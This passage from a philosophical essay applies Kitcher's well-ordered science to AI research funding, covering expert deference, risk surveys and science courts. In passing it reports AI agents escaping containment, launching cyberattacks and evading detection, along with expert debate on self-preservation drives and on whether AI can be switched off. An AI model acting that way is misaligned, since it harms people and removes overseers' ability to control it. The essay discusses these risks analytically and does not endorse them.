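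They may also find that their original goals were wrong. Richardson, in *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society*, complains that Kitcher tends to treat people's ends as given. Richardson prefers Dewey's view that people remake their aims when they run into obstacles. The warehouse worker might begin by asking for a higher income. Once she learns that a machine could do her job and that the state might pay her anyway, she may realize that she also wanted to be useful. Kitcher allows for such changes, because his deliberators revise their preferences twice, but he says much more about how they learn to pursue their goals than how they come to question them.

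### Who gets a say

Kitcher's deliberators represent everyone in a society, and each group has representatives in proportion to its size. But research also affects people outside the society that pays for it. Kitcher's example is a country whose research on diabetes takes the place of research on malaria.

In his 2001 book, Kitcher argues that citizens who pay for research may not ignore everyone else, partly because their country may owe its wealth to historical accident or past injustice. But he also thinks a meeting of representatives of the whole species would be hopeless, because they would not share democratic ideals or see themselves as partners. The teaching meant to help them understand one another would either fail or change them so much that they no longer represented the people they came from.

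Kitcher's compromise gives votes only to citizens but requires them to first learn what outsiders need. Like outsiders, future generations have no vote, but the deliberators must consider them. He says he has no compelling defense of this arrangement.

Kitcher's rule, which gives citizens the vote but obliges them to hear outsiders' views, fits the diabetes example better than it fits AI. The person with malaria loses a benefit that someone else's money might have bought, and it is at least arguable that those who provide the money should decide. AI research can also put outsiders in danger. People can copy a model and run it in another country within hours, and a system that escaped its developers' control could do harm in any country. Suppose a country with a twentieth of the world's population receives most of the profits from a risky line of research, while the possible harm would fall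 evenly on everyone. Its citizens would cast all the votes but bear only about a twentieth of the harm. They would have to listen to everyone else, but that is weak protection for the people who face most of the risk.

By 2011 Kitcher had changed his mind. In *Science in a Democratic Society*, as Brown reports, the ideal conversation includes all humans, present and future, and perhaps sentient animals. Kitcher (2013), in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, calls the new version "internationalist and cosmopolitan". He asks why anyone should divide people by nation rather than, for instance, by the size of their tax bills. He also doubts that anyone could justify neglecting the needs of poor countries in a forum where people from those countries were represented.

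This version includes everyone whom AI might harm, but it is much harder to apply because nobody can ask future people what they want. If each group had representatives in proportion to its size, as in the 2001 book, future people might far outnumber the living and decide everything. Their number also depends partly on the decision, since a bad enough catastrophe would leave no future people to represent. Kitcher says the conversation should include the perspectives that are likely to appear in our future, but the deliberators cannot know which those are until they have chosen an agenda. His earlier worry about a meeting of the whole species also remains. The later version deals with it by assuming that the participants engage fully with one another, which makes the ideal easier to describe but does not help anyone imitate it.

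### Larroulet Philippi: nobody can know the answer

Larroulet Philippi argues that Kitcher's ideal fails because it consists of the deliberators' answer, and nobody can find out what that answer is. If so, nobody can compare a real research agenda with the ideal.

He makes the point by comparing Kitcher with the political philosopher John Rawls, who also worked out an ideal by imagining a discussion. Rawls's deliberators choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them who they will be. Rawls deliberately kept the problem simple by having them all pursue the same basic goods and choose from a short list of principles. Philosophers still disagree about which principles they would choose.

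Kitcher's deliberators represent every human perspective, including those of people not yet born, and they must settle how much funding each research project receives. Even ten projects with three possible funding levels each would allow 59,049 different agendas. Kitcher concedes that in many cases it is hard to predict what the deliberators would decide.

Kitcher does claim to know one conclusion the imagined deliberators would reach, about research on disease. Under what Reiss and Kitcher (2009) call the fair-share principle, in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, each disease should receive a share of the world's research money that matches its share of the suffering caused by disease. A disease responsible for 6% of the suffering would get 6% of the money, at least if researchers had an equal chance of making progress on every disease. By this measure,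 Kitcher writes, many of the conditions that afflict the world's poor receive a hundredth or less of what they should. If the principle follows from the ideal, the ideal gives clear guidance in at least one field.

Larroulet Philippi replies that the principle works only within medicine, where diseases can be compared on a single scale, suffering, and that no such scale covers medicine, education and cosmology together. The second reply is that Kitcher can't use well-being as the scale, because he rejects any objective measure of it and nobody knows what well-being consists of for each person.

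The other reply is more damaging, because it applies within medicine too. Informed and considerate people might reject the fair-share principle for another. For example, two diseases might cause equal suffering, but relieving a given amount of it might cost twice as much for one as for the other.

| Principle | How to divide the money |
|---|---|
| Relieve the most suffering overall | All of it to the cheaper disease |
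| Make an equal effort for each group of patients | Half to each |
| Achieve equal results for each group | Two-thirds to the costlier disease |
| Help the worst-off first | Depends on which patients are worse off in other ways |

The fair-share principle gives half to each if one ignores the difference in cost, but Kitcher wants the deliberators to take such differences into account and does not say how. His description of them does not show which row they would choose. *On the unfairness of the fair-share principle for health research* (2025) argues that they should reject the fair-share principle. Estimates of how much harm each disease does count only its immediate causes. A budget based on these estimates neglects research into the social conditions that make people ill, and so treats some groups unfairly.

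A fair-share principle for AI safety would have the same problem. Under it, funders might divide the money among kinds of failure according to the harm each is expected to cause. But reasonable people disagree about how to compare fraud, which harms a few people every day, with a disaster that may never happen, and about whether to spend more on the failures that researchers know how to prevent.

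Jamieson raised a similar suspicion in his 2002 review in Issues in Science and Technology. Kitcher expects his deliberators to reject research that benefits one part of society and harms another. Jamieson imagines a policy that brings enormous benefits to everyone except the very worst-off, who lose so little that they hardly notice. He sees no argument that would stop the deliberators from adopting it, unless Kitcher assumes his conclusion, and he suspects that Kitcher has attributed his own opinions to them. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, because a safety researcher and an entrepreneur could each sincerely imagine the ideal discussion, and each would probably imagine the deliberators agreeing with them.

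### Could a real panel find out?

A group of real citizens might be able to produce the result of the ideal discussion even if philosophers can't predict it by reasoning alone. Kitcher proposes that a small representative group, informed about needs and research prospects, try to balance the available resources. Irzık and Kurtulmus, in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, accept that nobody can know the outcome of the ideal discussion, but think critics have overlooked Kitcher's suggestion that deliberative polling could approximate it.

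Larroulet Philippi rejects this too. He argues that a panel's answer could predict the imagined deliberators' answer only if the panel resembled them to a reasonable degree. The deliberators represent every interest that research could affect, anywhere and at any time. They understand a wide range of research, and each is committed to advancing what the others want. A few hundred volunteers at a weekend event fall far short of this, as the modest gains in knowledge at the Meta and Stanford forum on AI glasses suggest.

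A panel that comes closer to the ideal conditions may not come closer to the ideal answer. Suppose an event taught citizens of one country a great deal about AI but nothing about how it affects people abroad. They might become much better at pursuing their own country's advantage, and their agenda could end up further from the one Kitcher has in mind than if they had learned less.

Keren is more hopeful about knowing what an informed public would decide. In his later paper, he sees no reason in principle why we couldn't know this, and he notes that deliberative polls are designed to find out. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a good poll might show what the citizens of one country would say after a few days of learning, but Kitcher's deliberators represent all of humanity and have had all their factual errors corrected.

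### Keren: why should an imagined vote count?

Even a perfect prediction of what the deliberators would choose would not explain why anyone should follow their choice. Keren looks for a reason in the usual arguments for democracy and finds none that works.

Some of those arguments appeal to good effects, such as better decisions. The mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than a single voter. If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But imagining a vote that meets these conditions does not reveal how it would turn out. Keren adds that if societies could get the benefits of democracy by imagining votes, they would have a strong reason to stop holding real ones. Anyone who defends real elections by their good effects must therefore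 think that imagining elections is not enough to produce those effects.

Equality looks more promising, since Kitcher's complaint about neglected diseases is largely a complaint about unequal treatment. But Keren argues that it doesn't support the ideal either. If equality means a fair distribution of benefits, an imaginary vote may not produce one, because the result depends on what the members of that community happen to want. If equality means equal political power, a community might use its equal votes to adopt a principle of justice, and that principle might then call for a different way of setting the research agenda. (Keren also argues from people's right to spend their own money on research, which matters most for companies.)

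He adds that equal concern for people does not always require giving them an equal say. Suppose two agendas differ only in which questions of pure curiosity they pursue. The choice most affects the scientists who devote their lives to those questions, so a rule that weighed everyone's welfare equally might give them more influence. This argument is weak for most AI research, which could change the lives of people who have no interest in it.

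In later work, Kitcher gives his view a deeper foundation by arguing that ethical questions in general, including what the goals of science should be, should be settled by an ideal conversation among equals. Keren replies that such a conversation might endorse, for example, utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize total welfare. Utilitarians would then set the research agenda in whatever way did the most good, whether or not everyone had an equal vote.

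Keren rejects an analogy between a public that can't make an informed decision about science and an unconscious patient. Doctors often try to choose what such a patient would have chosen. They should withhold a blood transfusion from a Jehovah's Witness who would have refused it, even if the transfusion would be best for her health. This seems to offer a precedent for following decisions that nobody has made, but Keren borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark about Rawls that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Keren argues that the Jehovah's Witness lives with the consequences of her own values, whereas an imagined majority would impose its values on other people. Her hypothetical choice also follows from convictions she really holds, while the views people form at a deliberative poll may not match any that the wider public holds.

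Keren concludes that the imagined result has no authority, but it can serve as evidence. If funders follow an agenda that ideal deliberators would reject, something may have gone wrong with the funders. Someone whose priorities differ from the deliberators' should ask whether she has given her own interests too much weight. An AI researcher who suspects that well-informed outsiders would cut his project has a reason to reconsider it, but he may still be right. This modest use seems defensible, though Larroulet Philippi's objection still applies, because a warning is useful only to people who have some idea of what the deliberators would reject.

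### Do reformers need an ideal?

Kitcher usually replies that his critics confuse a goal with the means of reaching it. He made this point in *Reply to Helen Longino* (2002), after Longino, a fellow philosopher, described well-ordered science as his vision of how to govern science. This is a good reply to the complaint that the imagined discussion is impractical, but it does not answer Larroulet Philippi, who accepts the distinction between goal and means and argues that the goal itself is unknown.

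Kitcher has a better reply to the charge that the future is too uncertain for such judgments. He observes that families plan for an uncertain future and change their plans as they learn more, and that it would be foolish for them to give up and choose at random. Research planners can also revise their plans as they learn. But a family can usually say what it wants, and Larroulet Philippi's complaint is that nobody can say what the ideal deliberators would want.

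Sen objects that people can recognize an improvement without a picture of perfection. He also argues that knowing the perfect state would not be enough to judge improvements, because it does not show which of two imperfect states is closer to it. Suppose the ideal agenda spent 40% of its money on cures, 30% on safety and 30% on everything else. One real agenda spends 40%, 10% and 50%, and another spends 20%, 30% and 50%. The first is 20 points short on safety, and the second is 20 points short on cures. Judging which agenda is better requires knowing how much harm each shortfall does, as well as the ideal percentages.

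Kitcher comes close to Sen's position in a story about his family's dog, Bertie, who escaped two or three hours before the coyotes would come out at sunset. Four people had two likely routes to search. They couldn't calculate the best plan, but they could see that sending all four along the same route would be a mistake. Kitcher concludes that thinking about how to organize research can help people avoid very bad strategies even when they can't find the best one. He also warns that the example is easy because it has one specific goal, and that the difficulties begin when people try to plan research as a whole.

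### More safety research, or less?

Larroulet Philippi's argument is strongest against a complete agenda that sets the funding for every project. It is weaker on the much coarser question of whether a society should do more or less safety research than it does now, because that question has only two answers, and people with different goals might give the same one.

The example of the patient, the worker and the parent shows when this would happen. Suppose that moving some money from capabilities research to safety research would set back cures and incomes by one unit each, leave privacy unchanged, and improve the chances of avoiding a catastrophe by either two or three units. Multiplying each change by the points each person gave that outcome produces these scores, where a positive number means the person gains by her own standards.

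| Gain in avoiding a catastrophe | Patient | Warehouse worker | Parent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units | −15 | −15 | +55 | +25 |
| Three units | +10 | +10 | +100 | +120 |

If the gain is three units, all three people favor the move, although they disagree about what matters most. They don't need to agree on a list of goals, vote, or know the ideal agenda. If the gain is two units, a majority opposes the move even though it would raise the total. Whether to make the move then depends on how one combines their preferences, which Kitcher's procedure leaves unsettled.

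The comparison is closer to Sen's approach than to Kitcher's, because it starts from the present agenda and asks whether one change would improve it. Kitcher's ideal still helps in choosing whose weights to try, including those of people who are usually left out, and it requires that these people know what the research involves. If the change looks good under all the weights that informed people might plausibly hold and funders still refuse to make it, which is roughly the warning sign Keren describes, they owe the public an explanation.

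A fair test would have to include people from other countries and generations, whose interests could favor either safety or faster research. They share the danger of a catastrophe and may receive little of the profit, which favors safety. But someone in a poor country with an untreated disease may care more about a quick cure than anyone in the country that funds the research, and future generations would benefit from cures as well as from survival.

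In the example, the patient and the worker change their minds when the expected gain from safety research rises above 2.6 units, even though their values stay the same. They can't estimate that gain themselves, so their answer depends on which experts they believe.

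## Deciding which experts to believe about AI research

The patient and the warehouse worker need someone to tell them how much safety research would achieve, and Kitcher's third step is a way to find the right people. In the chapter that follows *Organizing Inquiry*, he has the deliberators choose a group they trust on scientific matters in general. That group defers to a smaller one on questions in a particular field, which defers to a still smaller one on a subfield. The specialists at the end of this chain estimate how likely a project is to produce each outcome on the deliberators' list.

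Kitcher notes that people may dispute who the experts are, that the experts may be able to give only a wide range of probabilities, and that they may disagree with one another. In each case, he would include all the answers. The arbitrator would receive a record of what each group of experts says and how much support it has among deliberators who know the current science and the groups' past performance.

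An invented record for the example might look like this:

| Group of experts | Share of informed deliberators who trust it most | Estimated gain from safety research |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 3 to 5 units |
| B | 35% | 0 to 1 unit |
| C | 25% | 1 to 3 units |

Kitcher tells the arbitrator to choose the agenda that best fits the majority view among the people most often considered experts. Here that means Group A, whose middle estimate is 4 units. The patient and the worker require 2.6, so they and the parent would all favor the move. But an arbitrator could instead average the three middle estimates, weighted by support, which gives about 2.3 units, and the patient and the worker would then oppose the move. Kitcher says in a footnote that there are several formal ways to treat the problem, and he simply supposes that the arbitrator will judge as intelligent, reasonable and disinterested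 people do. Such people could defend either method, so even a complete and honest record may not settle the agenda.

Experts can also be judged by their track records, but nobody has one for predicting AI catastrophes. Experts do have track records on nearer questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. Events can show which group was closer, but an expert who is right about mathematics may still be wrong about catastrophes.

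### Following the chain into AI

The early links in the chain look easy, since most people would send a question about AI to scientists, and most scientists would pass it to AI researchers. The next links look harder because AI researchers are not the obvious experts on every way that AI might cause harm. A virologist knows more than a programmer about whether a model's advice would help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and an economist knows more about what happens to a town when its call center closes. The chain therefore has to lead to experts in many fields, and someone has to combine their answers.

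The last link, from AI researchers to specialists in AI risk, is the weakest, because researchers can hardly defer to specialists whose work they don't know. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various technical ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. Safety researchers regard the idea as basic, but 63% of the experts had at most heard of it.

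Some experts who know the research on AI's dangers think it rests on a mistake. They also have a reasonable worry about who enters the field, since people who study a danger for a living have usually decided beforehand that it is serious. Relying on these specialists will tend to produce high estimates of the danger whether or not it is great. The alternative is to rely on the experts who would otherwise defer to them, and who have read little about the question.

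### What the surveys found

Four surveys suggest what a real record would contain. The best known, which Katja Grace defends in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, asked researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similar. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) asked researchers an open question about their greatest worry. Field asked experts how far they agreed with nine statements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

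| People surveyed | Respondents | Response rate | Main result on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six leading AI venues, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Median chance of extinction or similar of 5%, or 10% on one version of the question |
| Authors of recent AI papers, 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% started; about 4% entered the analysis | 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry |
| Mostly machine-learning academics, published 2025 | 111 | 10% | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% called such risks overstated |
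| Invited AI experts, late 2025 | 272 | About 20% of the invitees the team could track | More than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 kinds of risk, out of 24 |

The 5% and 3% in the first two rows don't conflict, because they measure different things. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about the fraud she reads about every week. The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the replies. They counted worries about "alignment and control" (4%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately, and adding these would bring the total to about 8%.

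Each survey has critics. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how unsure they are. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She adds that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median, 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but it is also a reason to take the number less seriously, since people who had hardly considered the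 question gave the same answer as everyone else.

A median also hides a lot of disagreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that on one version of the 2023 question the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high answers. An arbitrator who used the mean instead of the median would work with a risk estimate about three times as large.

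The Delphi study's estimates are higher still, partly because its threshold for a catastrophe is lower, at a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. The experts gave a 21.5% chance that, if companies and governments carry on as they are, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, will cause a catastrophe by 2030. The 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% reflects uncertainty in the panel's average, not how much the experts disagreed. Their priorities varied widely. When each could name three top concerns, the most common, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

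### From the size of the danger to the value of research

The patient and the worker need to know how much safety research would reduce the danger, but these numbers measure only how large the danger is. Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely may also think that research can't prevent it.

The Delphi study comes a little closer with a second scenario, in which governments and companies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures against AI risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities then falls from 21.5% to 12%. But these measures could include laws, inspections and company rules as well as research. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different measures.

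For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 (about 10%) did so. Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance (whether solving its problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm) and for tractability (whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress). Multiplying the two averages gave a score for promise out of 25.

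The top area, with a score of 21.25, was the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, which could help forecast what the next model can do. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons came next, followed by tests for deception and then methods for monitoring AI agents. Eight areas scored well on importance but not on tractability. They include efforts to understand how models reason internally, which probably need more money and time.

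The ranking is fragile because it rests on few ratings. The specialists made 546 assessments, or about five per area, and only three people rated the importance of the top area. All three gave it the full 5 points. If one of them had given it 2, its score would have fallen to 17, and it would have dropped out of the top five. O'Brien and colleagues call their results directional. They did not ask anyone to compare safety research with capabilities research, so the survey can help to divide a safety budget but not to set its size.

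### Where experts and the public disagree

Whom citizens choose to believe matters more because experts and the public hold different views of AI. Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared their answers with a survey of the public, according to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues. About 21% of the scientists were positive about AI, compared with 4% of the public. Scientists were also about twice as likely to be ambivalent, defined as seeing both high risks and high benefits (41% compared with 21%).

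O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public. 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later.

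These results suggest that deferring to AI researchers would change people's hopes more than their fears. More than a third of the British public did not believe that AI could improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. The researchers may know of uses that the public has never heard of. They may also be thinking of people like themselves, who have interesting jobs and use AI by choice. The gap therefore comes partly from differences in knowledge, on which citizens should defer, and partly from whose lives each group has in mind.

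### Experts with something to gain

Kitcher disqualifies experts who have a personal stake in a project. In a footnote, he acknowledges the "obvious possibility" that, in the real world, everyone competent to judge a project has an interest in it. He replies that his definition needs only ideal experts, who know everything the actual experts know and have nothing to gain. That works for a definition, but it doesn't help a funder who needs real experts to consult.

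In AI, the rule would exclude nearly everyone. Company researchers earn their salaries and shares from the systems they would be judging, and safety researchers depend on funders who think those systems are dangerous. Academics have a less obvious stake. They compete with companies for staff and computing power, and many of them could apply for the money under discussion. Most respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worked in universities or research organizations, and a majority of all respondents thought the technology industry had too much say over AI research priorities. They may be right, but many of them would also benefit if universities had more say.

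The survey of research areas shows that the people who know an area best can also be those with a stake in its funding. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had led important papers in each area, and encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew. They in effect asked researchers whether another 10 million dollars for their own specialty would be well spent. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area that was both important and ready for progress.

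It is harder to say how much these interests distort what experts say. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But 43% of industry researchers, nearly as many as the 47% of academics, wanted companies to get explicit permission before training models on other people's work, a rule that would cost their employers money. Even where the groups differ, the job may not have caused the opinion, since people who think AI is safe are presumably more willing to work for an AI company.

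Disqualifying every expert with a stake in AI research would leave only people who know less about it. Citizens might do better to look for testimony that goes against the speaker's interest, such as a safety researcher's report that her own method has failed. This test can also mislead. A company that warns about its own models may lose some customers, but the warning also advertises how powerful the models are and may lead to regulations that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

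### Anderson's tests for laypeople

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that citizens can judge experts without judging the science. Laypeople first judge expertise by whether someone has training in the relevant field, does research in it and has the respect of others who work there. They then look for reasons to doubt the expert's honesty, such as conflicts of interest, past deception or a habit of misrepresenting opponents. They also check whether the expert submits work to review and answers objections, as a responsible inquirer would, instead of repeating claims that others have refuted. Finally, they find out whether the experts who pass these tests agree.

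Anderson applied the tests to global warming and found that anyone with an ordinary education and web access could easily use them. She also noted that American opinion still lagged behind the scientific consensus, so people may not use a test even when it is easy.

AI is a harder case. Field found that experts' beliefs fall into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that its users can control. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own and that someone can always turn them off. People in the other cluster expect advanced AI to act more like an agent, with a self-preservation drive that nobody designed. The table gives average agreement with three of Field's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

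| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety column rests on only about ten people, most of them from a fellowship program to which Field also belonged.

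Researchers with similar expertise disagree about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger civilization, while LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero. Among less eminent experts, Field found that people in the "tool" camp knew less about safety research, while the most worried experts knew slightly less about machine learning. Which camp is more expert depends on which subject one considers relevant, and the camps disagree about that too.

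Both camps include people with something to gain and people who call their opponents names, usually "doomer" or "accelerationist". A layperson can fairly rate these individuals lower on honesty, but not everyone else who shares their conclusions.

Responsibility is a more useful test, because it requires something specific of each side. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and tried to avoid detection. An expert who believes that people can always turn AI off should have an answer to these incidents, for example that they were ordinary security failures that better engineering would have prevented. An expert who expects AI to escape human control should be able to say what evidence would make him less worried. Otherwise he can dismiss any system's good behavior as pretense.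 Some members of each camp would pass this test and others would fail it.

The last test, agreement, gives only a partial result. All three of Field's groups leaned towards the view that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and industry researchers disagreed even more firmly than safety researchers with the claim that safety work wastes time. A layperson can therefore reject the claim that serious experts all dismiss the danger, or that they all expect disaster. But the experts don't agree on a number. In the running example, the parent favors the move to safety research if the gain is above about 0.8 units, so broad agreement that the research does some good might be enough for her. The patient and the worker, who need more than 2.6, would still not know whether to favor it.

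### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to Kitcher's inclusive record. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members to an advisory panel. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and then senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and the advisory panel reviewed the whole text.

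The contributors are a good mix. The senior advisers include Hinton, Arvind Narayanan and Dietterich, who had refused to answer the extinction survey. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who was in the writing group, have argued that AI is a "normal technology". Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the reviewers. Kitcher's rule would disqualify these companies, but they know things about their own models that outsiders don't. The writers kept the final say and used comments "where appropriate", which seems a sensible way to get that knowledge without giving the companies control.

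In other ways the report is further from what Kitcher describes. His record keeps the groups apart and shows how much support each one has. Bengio and colleagues describe a process that ends in a single text for which the chair is responsible, with a disclaimer that it may not match the views of any individual contributor. The report's summary says that progress by 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically. That is honest, but an arbitrator would want to know how likely each path is and who thinks so. The 2026 edition also covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition included. A citizen who read only this report would learn little about some of the harms that worry the public most.

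Bengio's position raises the question of disinterest again. He chairs the report, campaigns publicly for stronger action and co-chairs a separate United Nations panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, has a wider scope that includes education, human rights and the environment. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Because the two reports share a leader, agreement between them counts for less than agreement between two unconnected groups. Still, a rule against chairs with strong opinions would exclude most people who have studied the subject for long.

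### Values inside the estimates

Kitcher's procedure assumes that citizens can state their goals and then leave experts to estimate probabilities. The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk disputes this in her book *Politics and Expertise* (2021), which Alexander Stern reviewed in *Judging the Science* (Issues in Science and Technology). She argues that when science is deeply uncertain, researchers have to make value judgments to reach any conclusion. Her examples include AI, climate change and COVID-19. If she is right, citizens who set the goals and then withdraw let experts make some of their value judgments for them.

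Suppose a team must decide whether to report that a model is dangerous. If missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the team should raise the alarm whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. Two teams that both put the probability at 30% could therefore publish opposite findings if they weighed the mistakes differently. In his statement on the UN report, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. LeCun could likewise accept this as a fact and draw a different conclusion from it, because it is alarming only to someone who thinks that developers should have to prove their systems safe.

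Kitcher partly answers this by asking experts for probabilities rather than verdicts. Both teams could report 30%. But someone must still decide which outcomes the probability covers. The Delphi study put a million deaths, a loss of 100 billion dollars and the global collapse of democracy at the same level of severity. Saeri and colleagues concede that these may not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong closer to 100 million deaths. Their scale did not directly count harm to animals or to AI systems. The 21.5% estimate therefore depends on a judgment about which harms are equally bad. A citizen who would risk 100 billion dollars for faster cures, but not a million lives, can't tell from that number how likely each loss is.

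Experts could fix this problem by giving a separate estimate for each kind of harm, and Kitcher's inclusive record could hold those estimates. Other choices would remain, such as how far to trust a laboratory test as a guide to how a system behaves in use, and there are too many of these for citizens to settle in advance. Pamuk therefore wants citizens to examine scientific findings when someone is about to act on them.

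Her model of honest experts is a committee of engineers whom the French government asked in 1801 to choose between two tunnel projects for a canal. The engineers decided that they were not qualified to make the final choice and submitted majority and minority opinions. Napoleon was furious that he still had to decide. By Kitcher's standard, the engineers had done their job because they had produced an inclusive record.

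### A science court

Pamuk proposes a court in which randomly chosen citizens hear rival experts and recommend a policy. She adapts it from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who suggested in the 1960s that teams of scientists argue over disputed facts before judges from unrelated sciences. President Ford set up a task force to study the idea, but the plan went no further after Jimmy Carter's election. Kantrowitz wanted his court to rule only on facts. Pamuk thinks facts and values are too entangled for this, so she would have citizens judge what should be done.

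A public petition would start a case, which for AI might be about whether the government should move a tenth of its AI research budget from capabilities to safety. The petitioners, helped by public money, would argue for one side and the court's staff for the other, and each would call its own experts. Pamuk would also give citizens some power to restrict research with foreseeable harms. A lawyer could question a witness about who pays her, or about why her estimate treats a financial loss like a massacre. The court would not need disinterested experts, because each side would have a reason to expose the interests of the other side's experts. Jurors could also apply Anderson's test of responsibility directly, by watching whether a witness answers an objection or avoids it.

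Stern likes Pamuk's diagnosis better than her proposed court, which he admits may seem far-fetched. He doubts that a jury could represent enough different interests, since many jurors would already have formed opinions. Legislators could ignore the verdict. He also fears that the most extreme and energetic activists would take over the proceedings and turn them into another place for spin. Pamuk answers doubts about jurors' competence by citing research on juries and citizens' panels, which she says shows that ordinary people cope well with complex decisions. She also thinks that a false claim does less damage after experts have refuted it in public than when it circulates unchallenged. Neither reply removes the danger that activists would take over, which would depend on who could afford to bring petitions and hire good advocates.

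Another weakness of a court with two sides is that it gives each side equal time, so a view that one expert in twenty holds may look as well supported as its rival. The court could reduce this problem by showing jurors a record like Kitcher's before any witness speaks, with the share of experts behind each position and the response rate of every survey. Jurors in a case about AI would then know that experts are divided and that most of the researchers contacted for the surveys didn't respond.

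## How well anyone can predict what research will yield

Knowing exactly how experts are divided will help jurors little if none of those experts can foresee what research will produce. The arbitrator's agenda would then be guesswork, however carefully citizens chose their goals and experts.

Estimating a project's yield requires predicting whether the project will succeed on its own terms, whether people will find the result useful, and whether it will do harm. Suppose a team wants to build a test that detects deceptive AI models. The team might have a 50% chance of building a test that works, and companies might have a 40% chance of using it if it does. The chance that the project makes anyone safer is then 20%. There might also be a 5% chance that a careless developer trains a model against the test and so teaches it to deceive more skillfully. Errors in these estimates multiply. If the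 real chances of success and of use are each half the estimate, the chance of a benefit falls from 20% to 5%.

The predictions also require different knowledge. A machine-learning researcher may be a good judge of whether the test will work, but whether companies would use it depends on their budgets, customers and the law, and whether it does harm depends on what careless or malicious people do with it.

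### The argument from unpredictability

Many scientists think trying to predict what research will yield is hopeless and conclude that funders should let researchers follow their curiosity. The physicist Albert Fert won a Nobel Prize in 2007 for work on magnetism that greatly increased the capacity of hard drives, but he said he had not started with that aim. Polanyi called the practical benefits of science "doubly unpredictable" because they depend on discoveries that are themselves unpredictable.

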